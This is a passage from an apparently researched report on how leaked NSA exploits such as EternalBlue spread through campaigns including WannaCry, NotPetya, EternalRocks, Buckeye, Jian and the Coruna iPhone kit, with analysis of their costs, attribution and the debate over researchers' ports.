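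Cisco Talos found that Adylkuzz used both EternalBlue and DoublePulsar. Its operators added the miner and a central system that searched for victims and sent the software to them, so they didn't have to write a worm that spread from one infected computer to the next. The security company Forcepoint, quoted by Security Affairs, saw the same arrangement in Uiwix, another early user of EternalBlue. A central system takes less skill to build than a worm and gives the operator more control, but defenders can stop the spread by blocking the central servers.

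Robert Holmes, a Proofpoint vice president, told AFP that Adylkuzz was "much bigger than WannaCry", which a US official said had by then infected over 300,000 computers. But Holmes also said that Proofpoint didn't know how big Adylkuzz was, so his comparison is best treated as a guess. The timing is better supported, and it shows that criminals were already making money from EternalBlue when most of the public first heard of it.

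Others were using the exploit as well. The security company Cyphort ran a honeypot, a decoy computer that records what attackers do to it. In early May it recorded somebody using EternalBlue to install a remote access trojan, a program for secretly controlling a computer. That program did not spread by itself either. Cyber Defense Magazine counted at least three groups that had used EternalBlue in the weeks before WannaCry.

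Kulkarni and colleagues list two further cryptocurrency mining campaigns, Zealot and WannaMine, that used the leaked exploits to spread to other machines. They don't describe what WannaMine's developers changed, so it is hard to say how much skill the changes took.

The worm EternalRocks used the most of the leaked material. Miroslav Stampar, a security researcher at the Croatian government's computer emergency team, discovered it in May 2017, and The Hacker News reported that it used seven NSA tools, compared with WannaCry's two. Check Point identified the seven as two tools for examining targets, four exploits including EternalBlue, and DoublePulsar. The developer had to make these run in sequence without an operator and write the code that spread the worm between machines. This took more skill than typing an address into Fuzzbunch, but the NSA had built all the difficult components.

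Four of the seven tools in EternalRocks were exploits, and Microsoft's March patch stopped all four. The extra exploits mainly gave the worm another chance against unpatched machines on which EternalBlue failed. EternalRocks took control of computers and then waited, apparently so that its operator could use them later. It didn't encrypt files or demand money.

By June, criminals were also combining EternalBlue with much older malware. In *Threat Actors Leverage EternalBlue Exploit to Deliver Non-WannaCry Payloads*, a report from the security company FireEye, Islam, Glyer and colleagues (2017) found it delivering Nitol and Gh0st RAT, two programs for controlling other people's computers. FireEye had previously seen similar programs arrive by email or through a Windows vulnerability from 2014. The attackers needed little new code because they could keep their existing malware and change only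 how it got onto the machine.

### Whether researchers' ports helped attackers

Sean Dillon, a researcher at the security company RiskSense who writes as zerosum0x0, and his colleague JennaMagius rewrote EternalBlue to run in Metasploit, a free collection of exploits. Security staff use Metasploit to test their own networks, with permission, and criminals also use it. Rapid7 (2017), Metasploit's main commercial sponsor, announced the EternalBlue module on 20 May, eight days after WannaCry began.

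Porting EternalBlue to Metasploit was difficult even for specialists. The port's developers described weeks of effort and constant crashes in a comment reposted as *MS17-010 ETERNALBLUE reverse engineered and fully ported to Metasploit Framework*. Ordinary software for sending SMB messages was little help, because about 90% of the exploit's messages were malformed. The developers also stressed that they had rewritten the NSA's program as source code, so the port contained no opaque binary.

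FireEye blamed the Metasploit port for some of the later attacks. The company wrote that adding EternalBlue to Metasploit "has made it easy for threat actors to exploit these vulnerabilities", according to CyberScoop, and it expected more attackers to follow with other malware. A Rapid7 spokesperson replied in eWeek that WannaCry's developers had built it to extort money, whereas the Metasploit module let professionals check whether their organisations were vulnerable.

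FireEye complained about how people used the module, and Rapid7 answered by explaining what it was for, so both could be right. The port can't have added much to what attackers already had during the first wave. The mass DoublePulsar infections, Adylkuzz and WannaCry all came before Rapid7's announcement, and the leaked Fuzzbunch was already simple enough for a novice to use.

The Metasploit port could have mattered more afterwards, because readable source is easier to build into other malware and people who already knew Metasploit didn't need to learn the NSA's program. The attacks with Nitol and Gh0st RAT fit this explanation, but their timing alone doesn't prove it, since the attackers could have taken EternalBlue from the original leak.

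The evidence that criminals used defenders' other publications is more direct. The threat intelligence company SenseCy, cited by SC Media, reported in April that members of criminal forums had taken tutorials on the leaked exploits from security researchers and were sharing them. But defenders also depended on published research. Jennings's script made the infection counts possible, and Dillon published an analysis of DoublePulsar within about a week of the leak.

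Which tool a researcher publishes also matters. zerosum0x0 (2017) said that two or three weeks before the Shadow Brokers released EternalBlue, he had written a Metasploit scanner that detects machines without the March patch. An organisation can use such a scanner to find the computers it needs to fix without giving anyone a way to break into them, so the scanner provides much of the benefit that Rapid7 claimed for the exploit module. But a working exploit also lets staff check whether their other defences would stop a real attack, and a demonstrated break-in may persuade managers who ignored a list of missing patches.

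The case for Dillon's next ports seems weaker. In early 2018 he added three related NSA exploits, EternalSynergy, EternalRomance and EternalChampion, to Metasploit. According to SecurityWeek, the leaked versions had worked only on some older releases of Windows, and he extended all three to every version since Windows 2000. Microsoft had patched the flaws almost a year earlier, but a defender had now published exploits that worked on more unpatched machines than the leaked originals did.

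### Later detections of EternalBlue

Matthew Hickey, founder of the security consultancy Hacker House, predicted in April 2017 that attackers would use the leaked tools for many years. He was right for at least the first two years. In the first half of 2019, Trend Micro detected WannaCry more often than all other ransomware families combined, according to the company's *Putting the Eternal in EternalBlue*.

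It is unclear how often people still try EternalBlue, because there doesn't seem to be a comparable public count for 2025 or 2026. The 2019 figures are no substitute, because they are old and cover only one worm that carries the exploit.

Detection counts also don't measure successful attacks. Security software records a detection when it recognises malware or hostile traffic, which it often then blocks. A single neglected computer that still carries a worm can set off detections on many others, so the total can remain high with few new victims and nobody running the campaign. A successful attack on a machine without such software isn't counted. The DoublePulsar scans of April 2017 came closer to measuring successes, because a machine normally gave the reply the scans looked for only if somebody had already broken into it.

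## How WannaCry and NotPetya used the same exploit

WannaCry began to spread on 12 May 2017, 28 days after the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. NotPetya followed on 27 June, 74 days after the leak. North Korea was probably behind WannaCry and Russia behind NotPetya. Both groups combined the leaked exploit with tools that worked without it, so it is unclear how much damage they could have done if the NSA's tools had never leaked.

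### WannaCry before and after EternalBlue

WannaCry's developers had been using it for three months before they added EternalBlue. The security company Symantec traced the first known attack to 10 February 2017. The attackers broke into a single organisation and ran a version of Mimikatz, a tool that extracts passwords from a Windows computer's memory. They used a second program to log in to the network's other computers with the stolen passwords, copy WannaCry onto them and start it. Within two minutes, WannaCry was on more than 100 computers.

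From 27 March, the attackers used a new version against at least five more organisations. Symantec reconstructed the attack on one of them. The attackers installed a backdoor, extracted passwords a few minutes later and then did nothing for three days. They came back to scan the network, left for another two days, and returned to list its computers before releasing the ransomware. The attack on that one organisation took most of a week, and somebody had to direct each stage by hand.

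The May version was almost identical except for how it spread. Each infected computer searched its own network and the wider internet for machines with the flaw, used EternalBlue to install the DoublePulsar backdoor on them, and sent a copy of WannaCry through it. The attackers no longer had to steal passwords or break into each organisation separately.

Nguyen, Alain and colleagues, in *How Fast Does Malware Leveraging EternalBlue Propagate?*, measured how fast WannaCry spread on a closed network of 50 virtual computers running unpatched Windows 7. They released it on one computer, timed how long it took to infect the rest, and repeated this ten times. On average, the worm took 836 seconds, or about 14 minutes, to infect all 50. About half of the computers passed it on to at least one other, and in nearly a fifth of cases they did so within 50 seconds of their own infection. Some computers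 crashed with the kind of blue screen that had troubled the NSA, but they restarted still unpatched, so WannaCry could infect them later.

The February attack, which used stolen passwords, had been much faster. The comparison is rough because the networks were different, but it suggests that EternalBlue did little to speed up WannaCry inside an organisation that the attackers had already entered. EternalBlue instead let it spread from one organisation to the next without anyone having to break in.

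WannaCry's developers may not have taken the exploit directly from the leak. Sean Dillon's company, RiskSense, posted rewritten source code for it on GitHub on 9 May, three days before WannaCry, according to the criminal complaint that the U.S. Department of Justice later brought over the attack. The blog emptywheel interprets the complaint as meaning that WannaCry used RiskSense's code. If so, the researchers' port contributed to the first wave of attacks, even though Rapid7 did not announce the Metasploit module until 20 May. Three days is not long to build an exploit into a worm, but the developers already had a finished ransomware program to put it in. They had also had the NSA's original for more than three weeks, so they might have managed without the port, though perhaps not as soon.

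### How one web domain stopped WannaCry

Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, stopped most of the WannaCry outbreak on its first day without realising it, as he described in MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017). Records of internet lookups suggest that the campaign began at about 8 a.m. UTC. Hutchins came back from lunch at about 2:30 p.m. British time (1:30 p.m. UTC), obtained a sample of the worm and ran it on a test computer. It tried to contact a web domain that nobody owned, so he registered it. By then the worm had been spreading for at least five and a half hours.

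Registering the domain was routine for Hutchins, who in the previous year had registered several thousand unclaimed domains that botnets contacted for orders. Whoever registers such a domain can count the infected machines that contact it and warn their owners.

One of Hutchins's employees then read the code and told him that registering the domain had triggered the encryption of everybody's files, but Darien Huss, a researcher at Proofpoint, had just posted the opposite on Twitter. Hutchins ran the sample twice to check. WannaCry did nothing when the domain was reachable, but it encrypted the test computer when he blocked the connection.

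The program first tried to connect to the domain. It shut down if the connection succeeded, and otherwise went on to encrypt files and spread. Hutchins came to think this check was a clumsy defence against researchers, though people have called it a kill switch, meaning a deliberate way for the makers to stop their own worm. Researchers often run malware in a sandbox, an isolated environment that imitates a normal computer. Some sandboxes answer requests for any web domain, even one that doesn't exist, so a program that gets an answer from a nonexistent domain is probably in a sandbox and can shut down before researchers learn much about it.

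WannaCry's developers made the mistake of having it check a single fixed domain. Once Hutchins had registered that domain, every copy that could reach it got an answer and shut down as if it were in a sandbox. He contrasted this with Necurs, older malware that contacts five random domains and shuts down only if all five return the same address, so registering one domain in advance would not stop it.

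The registered domain came closer to a recall than any other measure against these tools, because it disabled copies that nobody had located. But Hutchins could do this only because the developers had accidentally made it possible, and he wrote that nothing prevented them from removing the domain check and trying again. On 15 May, Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) described a new version that checked a different domain. Check Point registered that domain, and infected machines were soon contacting it about once a second. The rest of the code was similar, so somebody had probably edited an existing copy. They could have deleted the check instead, which would have left no domain to register.

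Even the original version could do damage on a computer that could not reach the domain, for example because its network had no internet access. An administrator who blocked the domain because it looked suspicious would have removed the protection, as Hutchins had done on his test machine. Somebody also had to keep the domain online for as long as copies circulated.

### Damage to hospitals, and the attribution to North Korea

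WannaCry affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the UK National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), an inquiry into the effect on the National Health Service in England. It infected 34 of England's 236 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and related services, and locked them out of some of their devices. Another 46 trusts reported disruption without being infected, often because they had shut down email and other systems as a precaution. WannaCry also infected 603 other organisations, including 595 family doctors' practices.

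Five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere. NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments but had not recorded follow-up appointments. It estimated a total of 19,494 by assuming the usual rate of about 1.8 follow-ups for each first appointment. At least 139 patients with urgent referrals for possible cancer lost their appointments. No trust reported harm to a patient, but the National Audit Office based this only on the absence of reports through the normal channels.

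The registered domain seems to have protected many hospitals. Of the 34 trusts that lost access to devices, 29 were in the north, the Midlands or the east of England, which NHS England believed was because WannaCry reached those regions earlier in the day. Another 21 trusts had computers that contacted the domain but did not lock anybody out. Some had probably been infected after Hutchins disabled the worm, though others may have been contacting the domain as part of their own security checks.

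The attack made little money. Victims paid roughly $140,000 in bitcoin, about 70 cents for each of the 200,000 computers, and no NHS organisation paid. The NHS had not worked out what the attack cost it. John Demers, a US assistant attorney general, put the worldwide damage at "hundreds of millions, if not billions" of dollars, which is too vague to compare closely with other attacks.

Demers was speaking when the US government unsealed charges against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* alleges that Park belonged to the Lazarus Group, a hacking team that worked for the North Korean government and had also attacked Sony Pictures and stolen $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank. No court has tried these allegations.

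The link to Lazarus seems strong. WannaCry and a backdoor from earlier bank attacks contained an identical list of 75 encryption methods, which suggests a connection, though one group could have copied another's code. Symantec also found three pieces of Lazarus malware on the network of the first WannaCry victim. This is stronger evidence, because hardly anyone outside the group would have had WannaCry in February. Symantec said its technical evidence pointed only to Lazarus and could not identify the state or people behind it. The link to North Korea's government rests on the FBI's investigation, which traced email accounts used by the same hackers to North Korean internet addresses.

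### NotPetya's entry and its false ransom demand

NotPetya's makers put it into an update for M.E.Doc, accounting software that many Ukrainian businesses used for their taxes, according to the International Cyber Law Toolkit's *NotPetya (2017)*. This let them infect their first victims without an exploit. In an early analysis, the security company LogRhythm said only that the software's updater had started some of the first infections. A computer that installed the update ran NotPetya even if it had Microsoft's patch, because the program came from a supplier the computer was set up to trust.

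From there, NotPetya looked for other computers mainly on the networks its victim belonged to. According to MITRE ATT&CK (2019), a public catalogue of attackers' methods, it used EternalBlue and another leaked exploit, EternalRomance. Its makers had also altered the DoublePulsar backdoor to reply differently when contacted, which suggests that they understood the NSA's code fairly well. NotPetya also spread with stolen credentials, meaning usernames and passwords or the equivalent data that Windows keeps in memory. For this it used code based on Mimikatz, which a French researcher had created in 2011, according to a case study by Columbia SIPA (2022). WannaCry's developers had spread their early versions in much the same way.

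NotPetya displayed a ransom demand on infected computers, but paying was useless. In real ransomware, the attacker keeps the decryption key and sells it to the victim. NotPetya erased the key for the disk's master file table, which Windows needs to find any file, as ePanorama's *A new Petya-like malware hit* explained at the time. The identification number it showed victims was meaningless, so the attackers could not have matched a payment to a computer. The email provider had also closed the address victims were supposed to write to. NotPetya got its name from its resemblance to Petya, an earlier piece of ransomware.

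Criminals sometimes write bad ransomware, so the missing key doesn't prove that destruction was the aim. But these attackers had broken into a Ukrainian software supplier and built an effective worm, so it seems unlikely that they forgot to make payment work.

In February 2018 the British and US governments blamed Russia for NotPetya. The White House named the Russian military and called the attack "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history", according to Defense Daily's *White House Blames Russian Military For NotPetya Global Cyber Attack*. The International Cyber Law Toolkit names the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Russia denied responsibility and pointed out that Russian computers had also been infected, Fortune (2018) reported. The Russian oil company Rosneft was among the victims. These infections are weak evidence of innocence, because a worm that spreads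 through company networks across borders can easily reach the country it came from.

### Why patched computers fell too

Microsoft's patch did not stop anyone from logging in with a valid password. If an administrator had logged in to an unpatched computer, NotPetya could take over that computer with EternalBlue and read the administrator's credentials from memory. It could then use them to log in to a fully patched computer that accepted them, copy itself across and run. This activity would look like the administrator's ordinary work.

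Each infected computer may hold the credentials of another user. Darknet Diaries, a podcast about hacking, described the process as unstoppable after a certain point. In Microsoft's (2017) laboratory tests, however, NotPetya used only the account it was already running under and one more from memory. It therefore mattered a great deal whose account it took, because an ordinary employee's might work on very few other computers, while a senior administrator's might work on all of them.

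The best evidence of how this worked in a real company comes from a harmless replica. At the end of June 2017, a client of the security firm NCC Group wanted to know whether its defences would have stopped NotPetya. *EternalGlue part one* (Whitehouse, 2017) explains that the firm agreed to rebuild the worm without the destructive part and with safeguards, including a list of the addresses it was allowed to enter and a way to shut it down remotely. The replica, EternalGlue, also reported how it had reached each computer.

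In its first live test, on an isolated engineering network, EternalGlue started from an account with few rights. Brough reports in *EternalGlue revisited* that it used exploits to take complete control of three unpatched machines. It then used credentials to spread through the rest of the network within ten minutes. Two minutes later it had control of the domain controller, the server that manages accounts for the whole network. It had reached all 107 machines by the time the client stopped the test after 45 minutes.

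In the company's main network, the replica took 30 minutes to find one unpatched computer in Switzerland. A security setting held it back at first, but after it reached a badly configured software development network, it infected more than 200 machines in 15 minutes. Its developers had by then changed it to evade the company's antivirus software, which had blocked some earlier attempts, so the result shows what an undetected worm could do.

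In other runs, every machine was patched. The developers told Infosecurity Magazine that the worm would then "not get through anything" from an ordinary user's account. It spread everywhere from an account with the highest rights, despite the patch.

EternalBlue did not even have to be reliable. Whitehouse wrote that attempts to exploit the flaw could succeed as rarely as one time in ten. If each attempt has a chance $q$ of working and the attempts are independent, the chance of taking at least one of $n$ unpatched machines is

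$$1-(1-q)^n$$

With $q=0.1$, this gives NotPetya a 27% chance of getting in if three machines are unpatched, 65% if ten are and 90% if 22 are. A company with thousands of computers could have patched 99% of them, and NotPetya would still have had a very good chance of getting in.

### What NotPetya cost

Early counts of computers infected by NotPetya were far too low. The New York Times, cited in CSHub's *NotPetya Cyber Attack Costs Maersk At Least $200M*, reported more than 12,500 infected machines in Ukraine and infections in 64 other countries by the end of the first day. The International Cyber Law Toolkit puts Ukraine's share of affected systems at 80%. If both figures were right, only about 3,000 machines would have been infected outside Ukraine. But Maersk alone, a Danish company with almost a fifth of the world's shipping capacity, had to replace tens of thousands of PCs and servers.

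The companies' own financial reports are better evidence. The Council on Foreign Relations compiled several of the losses disclosed in 2017, and CSHub's *NotPetya Costs Merck, FedEx, Maersk $800M* gives a breakdown for the drug company Merck of $135 million in lost sales and $175 million in other costs. Merck had to stop production and borrow vaccines from the US national stockpile. Later totals were mostly higher:

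| Company | Loss reported in 2017 | Later total |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | $310 million, with more expected | $870 million |
| FedEx | $300 million | $400 million |
| Saint-Gobain | – | $384 million |
| Maersk | $200–300 million | $300 million |
| Mondelez | About $150 million | $188 million |
| Reckitt Benckiser | – | $129 million |
| Nuance | $68 million | – |

These losses add up to about $2.3 billion. The widely quoted figure of $10 billion is a White House estimate of the worldwide total. More than three quarters of it would have to come from Ukrainian victims and from companies missing from the table, which is possible. When the security company Cybereason had counted $1.2 billion in disclosed losses, the Council on Foreign Relations already expected the real cost to be much higher. But the White House does not appear to have published its calculation, so outsiders can't check the estimate,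 and it could easily be wrong by several billion dollars in either direction.

### The two attacks compared

| | WannaCry | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|
| Days since the leak | 28 | 74 |
| Probable actor | Lazarus Group, for North Korea | Russian military intelligence |
| Apparent aim | Extorting money | Destroying data, mainly in Ukraine |
| NSA tools reused | EternalBlue, DoublePulsar | EternalBlue, EternalRomance, an altered DoublePulsar |
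| Other material reused | The group's own earlier ransomware | Mimikatz, elements of Petya |
| What the attackers added | An automatic search for victims; the domain check | Entry through M.E.Doc; spreading by credentials; encryption that nobody could reverse |
| What stopped it | A researcher registered the domain the same day | No central switch; it ran out of machines it could reach |
| Estimated cost | Hundreds of millions of dollars, perhaps billions | About $10 billion |

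NotPetya reached fewer countries than WannaCry but probably did more damage, partly because its victims could not recover their files even by paying the ransom. It also spread deep into the networks of a few very large companies, which its makers may not have intended.

The attacks also differed in speed. When Nguyen and colleagues ran NotPetya on their 50 test computers, it did nothing visible for about 20 minutes while it scanned the network and waited. It then infected a computer roughly every five seconds and had infected all of them 1,454 seconds after the test began. The first computer carried out every infection, because it finished before any of the others had begun to use the exploit. The wait would have given defenders some time if they had known what to look for.

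### How much of the damage came from the leak

Nearly all of WannaCry's spread depended on EternalBlue. Symantec knew of six organisations hit in the three months before the attackers added the exploit. If Symantec saw only one victim in ten, and each victim lost 200 computers, the total would have been 12,000 computers, or 6% of the 200,000 that the May version affected. Without EternalBlue, the attackers could have carried on stealing passwords indefinitely, but they would have had to spend days on each victim.

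They might have obtained a similar exploit some other way. Microsoft's patch of 14 March let skilled people locate the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of Windows. But RiskSense's specialists needed weeks to rewrite the exploit even with the NSA's version to work from, and starting from the patch alone would have been harder. Moreover, Microsoft issued the patch because the NSA had lost its tools. Without the theft, the flaw would probably have stayed open on far more computers, and Lazarus would probably not have known about it.

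The leak was only one of the causes. Every infected NHS organisation was running either unpatched Windows or a version too old to receive the patch. The National Audit Office said that properly managed firewalls would have protected even those organisations. These weaknesses explain why the NHS suffered more than some other institutions, but they had existed for years without an attack like WannaCry.

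NotPetya is much harder to judge. BeyondTrust, a company that sells software for restricting administrators' rights, had a commercial reason to emphasise stolen credentials, and BeyondTrust's *NotPetya ransomware* calls them the primary way it spread. The experiments show that this could be right or wrong depending on the network:

| Test | Machines taken with an exploit | Machines taken with credentials |
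|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 50 unpatched machines | 49 | 0 |
| Replica, 107 machines, starting from an ordinary account | 3 | About 103 |
| Replica, all machines patched, starting from an ordinary account | 0 | 0 |
| Replica, starting from an account with the highest rights | None needed | All |

The credentials failed in the laboratory, where the researchers had set up 50 computers only for the experiment. The 107-machine test was closer to an office network, where administrators log in to many machines. In that test, the exploits accounted for about 3% of the infections. Credential-stealing code similar to Mimikatz, which had not been stolen from a government, accounted for the rest.

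Although the exploits were used in 3% of the infections, they may have been necessary for all of them. The replica started with few rights and couldn't have got the credentials without first taking over an unpatched machine. If the client had patched those three machines, the worm would probably have infected nothing beyond its starting point.

How far this applies to the real NotPetya depends on the rights it had on the first computer in each company, and there seems to be no public count. Software that installs its own updates often has extensive rights, and an M.E.Doc computer that also held an administrator's credentials would have given NotPetya all it needed to spread without the exploit. Russia could therefore still have destroyed many computers in Ukraine without the leak. The worm would have stopped sooner in companies where the first computer held no useful credentials, and some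 of the multinationals might have lost only the computers in a Ukrainian office. The evidence doesn't support a percentage for the leak's share of the damage, but attributing the whole $10 billion to the leak assumes that NotPetya needed the exploit in every network, which is very unlikely.

It also matters whether the attackers got the tools from the publication or from the earlier theft. If the people who suspect Russia of the theft are right, its military intelligence service could have had EternalBlue even if the Shadow Brokers had published nothing. Another state could also have bought the tools, since the group had offered Windows files for sale in January 2017, as emptywheel points out, though there is no sign that any did. There is less doubt that the WannaCry attackers got EternalBlue from the publication. Lazarus was still breaking into organisations with stolen passwords at the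 end of March, a strange choice for a group that already had the exploit.

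## How state exploits spread by capture and resale

At least two hacking groups had NSA tools before the Shadow Brokers published any. According to Symantec's 2019 analysis *Buckeye*, a group called Buckeye attacked a target in Hong Kong with a version of the DoublePulsar backdoor on 31 March 2016, more than a year before the release of EternalBlue. An hour later it attacked an educational institution in Belgium. CERT-EU (2019), the computer emergency team of the EU's institutions, describes the group as Chinese.

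Buckeye may well have captured its copy of the tools when the NSA used them on a target. An attacker has to send an exploit to the target's computer, and anyone recording the traffic there can keep a copy. Encryption makes the recording harder to read, but the target's computer has to run the code, so a usable version has to exist there at least briefly. One former NSA employee had seen this danger in EternalBlue.

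### Buckeye and the case for capture

Buckeye installed DoublePulsar with its own program, Bemstour, which exploited two flaws in Windows file sharing. Two of the exploits that the Shadow Brokers later published, EternalRomance and EternalSynergy, used one of these flaws. To exploit it, an attacker also has to know how the target's memory is laid out, and each tool got this information in a different way. Bemstour used the other flaw, which Microsoft did not know about until Symantec reported it in September 2018.

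Buckeye must have had at least some of the NSA's material, because it used DoublePulsar, and two teams don't write the same program by accident. The shared flaw alone would not prove this, since Buckeye could have discovered it independently, as the studies of rediscovery show.

It is less certain how Buckeye got the tools. Symantec thought the group might have rebuilt them from recorded network traffic, possibly from an NSA attack it had observed. Buckeye never used Fuzzbunch, the NSA's program for operating its exploits, which suggests that it had only a few pieces of the collection. It also used a second flaw of its own, which it would have had less reason to do if it had stolen a finished exploit.

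The group's copy of DoublePulsar also differed from the leaked one: it had code for newer versions of Windows and an extra layer of disguise that the original developers may have added. So the group had probably seen a more recent version than the Shadow Brokers had. Symantec considered two other explanations, a poorly secured NSA server and a rogue insider, but found less technical support for either.

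In a press statement reprinted in Scoop's *Buckeye group used Equation Group tools pre-Shadow Brokers*, Symantec called Buckeye the first case it had seen of a group recovering unknown exploits used against it and attacking others with them. Its full analysis is less confident and supports capture only as the most likely explanation. According to CERT-EU's summary, nobody knew how Buckeye had obtained the tool.

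Buckeye used the tools sparingly. Symantec found attacks in Hong Kong, Belgium, Luxembourg, the Philippines and Vietnam, which were probably meant to steal information. In September 2016 the group introduced an improved version of Bemstour that also worked on 64-bit computers. Buckeye seemed to stop operating in mid-2017, and that November the United States indicted three alleged members. But somebody went on using Bemstour and DoublePulsar until at least September 2018. Either the group had continued quietly or it had passed the tools on.

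The case also bears on the NSA's decision to keep secret the flaws it knew about. For almost a year before Microsoft patched one of them in March 2017, the foreign group Buckeye was using it to attack people. Neither 2017 study of rediscovery would have counted this, because Buckeye told nobody about the flaw.

### Jian, a copy with the original's mistakes

On the day Microsoft patched the EternalBlue flaw, it also patched another flaw that the defence company Lockheed Martin had caught somebody exploiting. The exploit, now known as Jian, gave full control of a Windows computer to an attacker who was already running a program on it. Microsoft attributed it to a Chinese group called APT31 or Zirconium.

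Four years later, *The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021) showed that APT31 had copied Jian from the NSA. Itkin and Cohen, researchers at the security company Check Point, had searched for other programs containing an unusual table of settings from Jian and were surprised to find files from the Shadow Brokers' April 2017 release. One of those files contained EpMe, an exploit from 2013 or earlier for the same flaw.

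Two teams can find the same flaw independently, so Itkin and Cohen compared details that had nothing to do with the flaw. Both exploits arranged a set of fake objects in memory in almost the same order, although many other orders would have worked. Both used the same print job number, the same screen coordinates and the same two-character string, which speakers of Chinese, Korean and Japanese all found meaningless. The researchers' own reconstruction of EpMe still worked when they changed these values. The match could also mean that both teams copied a common source, but Itkin and Cohen found no sign of one.

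This shows that somebody copied, but not who copied whom. Several oddities suggest that the NSA's version came first:

- Jian contains code for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. The NSA's developers had shared part of EpMe's code with another exploit that did work on Windows 2000, and APT31 seems to have copied that part without needing it.
- APT31 changed how the program numbered some versions of Windows but left in place a later check that relied on the old numbers.
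- A message in Jian refers to an "overflow", which is a different type of flaw from the one it exploits.
- Both exploits create a window named "h", as the NSA's exploits had done since at least 2008.

The core of Jian is dated 27 October 2014, and the finished tool is dated May 2015. Programmers can fake such dates, but Microsoft issued its patch a month before the Shadow Brokers published EpMe, so APT31 could not have copied the published file.

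Unlike Buckeye, APT31 apparently had the exploit files themselves, in both 32-bit and 64-bit versions. Itkin and Cohen suggested that APT31 took them during an NSA operation against a Chinese target, during an NSA operation on a third party's network that APT31 was also watching, or by breaking into the NSA's infrastructure. An attack on one computer needs only one version, so having both perhaps suggests that APT31 took them from a server where the NSA stored its tools. But a target network with both 32-bit and 64-bit computers could also have exposed both versions. Jian is therefore strong evidence of copying but weaker evidence of capture.

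### How Coruna reached three users in a year

Coruna, a kit for taking over iPhones, seems to have spread by sale. An iPhone isolates the web browser from the rest of the system, so an attacker needs a chain of exploits, one to run code in the browser and others to escape it and control the kernel. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) lists 23 exploits that made up five complete chains. Together, the chains worked on iOS 13.0 (September 2019) through iOS 17.2.1 (December 2023).

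In February 2025, Google researchers captured parts of an exploit chain that a surveillance company's customer was using in highly targeted attacks. That summer they found the same code on many Ukrainian websites, including those of local shops and industrial suppliers. A suspected Russian espionage group, which Google calls UNC6353, had broken into the sites and was sending the exploits only to selected iPhone users in one area.

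By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put the complete kit on a very large number of fake websites, mostly about finance. One imitated a cryptocurrency exchange and urged people to visit on an iPhone. These sites tried to infect visitors in any location.

The criminals kept the exploits and used them to install a program that stole money. It searched people's notes for phrases such as "bank account" and took data from at least 18 apps, nearly all of them cryptocurrency wallets. Its log messages were in Chinese, and some of the text looked as if a language model had written it. The exploits had detailed notes in native English, so different people probably developed the exploits and the program.

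Google Threat Intelligence Group said it was unclear how the Coruna kit had moved between users, but the pattern suggested a market for "second hand" exploits. Capture could also explain some of the spread, since the exploits were sent to the phones of people who visited the sites hosting them. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, collected and decrypted every component of Coruna from links that still worked when Google published its report.

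However, the criminals had once used a debug version of the kit by mistake, which revealed the developers' internal names, including Coruna. Anyone who captured the kit from earlier attacks would probably have had only the disguised version, so the criminals more likely got their copy from someone with access to the developers' files, perhaps through several middlemen.

The mobile security company iVerify estimated that the attack affected at least 42,000 devices, according to CyberScoop's *Possible U.S.-developed exploits linked to first known ‘mass’ iOS attack* (2026). Briefly's *A Possible US Government iPhone-Hacking Toolkit*, which quotes WIRED's reporting, explains that a partner of iVerify counted connections to one of the criminals' command servers. This count would miss phones that reported to other servers, and it might include a phone more than once if it connected from several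 addresses. The estimate also leaves out victims of the Russian group and of the surveillance company's customer.

Rocky Cole, iVerify's co-founder, called Coruna a potential "EternalBlue moment". The comparison is reasonable in that criminals got very advanced tools. But Coruna was not a worm, and people had to visit a website to be infected. By late 2025 its victims were also using software about two years out of date, because Apple had patched the newest of the browser flaws in January 2024. WannaCry's victims, by comparison, had missed a patch that was two months old.

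### Whether Coruna came from the United States

Cole, who had spent years around the US defence industry, said that the notes in Coruna's code reminded him of insider jokes among American programmers. He told WIRED that these were "very likely" US government tools. iVerify's *First Known Mass iOS Attack* was more cautious. It reported similarities to earlier tools from groups affiliated with the US government and said that a state had probably built the kit. Native English and good programming are weak evidence of US origin, since several American allies also employ skilled English-speaking developers.

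The technical evidence concerns Operation Triangulation, a campaign against iPhones that Kaspersky disclosed in 2023 after finding that it was one of the targets. Two of Coruna's exploits use flaws from that campaign. The shared flaws prove little on their own, because details of both had long been public and other researchers had written their own exploits for them. Kaspersky (2026) therefore compared the code. It found that one of Coruna's kernel exploits was an updated version of the one used in Triangulation, and was confident that the same author had written both.

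If Kaspersky is right, Coruna and Triangulation have a common developer, but no one has shown who it was. The Russian government blamed the United States for Triangulation. The NSA declined to comment on that allegation, and Apple did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment on Coruna.

Schneier's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* quotes a TechCrunch report in which two former employees of the defence contractor L3Harris said that its hacking division, Trenchant, had developed at least part of Coruna. Both knew about the company's iPhone tools, but they spoke anonymously and outsiders can't check what they said. Their account and Kaspersky's comparison together make an American origin fairly likely, but don't establish that the kit belonged to the US government, because Trenchant also made tools for allied governments.

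### The Trenchant manager who sold exploits to Russia

Peter Williams, Trenchant's general manager, stole the company's exploits and sold them to a Russian broker. Williams is an Australian who had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency. He pleaded guilty to two counts of theft of trade secrets in October 2025, and a federal judge in Washington sentenced him to 87 months in prison in February 2026. The Record's *Former Trenchant exec pleads guilty to selling cyber exploits to Russian broker* dates the thefts to between 2022 and 2025.

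According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, Williams admitted in his plea agreement to stealing eight exploit components meant only for the US government and selected allies. He sold them to a Russian broker that openly advertises to customers including the Russian government. Prosecutors said he sold them for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, and the court ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million. Williams also admitted costing his employer $35 million.

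The written contracts provided for an initial payment and further payments for support. The broker had therefore arranged for help from a senior person at the company that made the exploit, whereas someone who captures an exploit has to work out alone how it works, as APT31 did with mixed success. CyberScoop reported that the US Treasury sanctioned the broker on the day of the sentencing. Neither the sentence nor the sanctions could recover the components, which the broker may already have sold to others.

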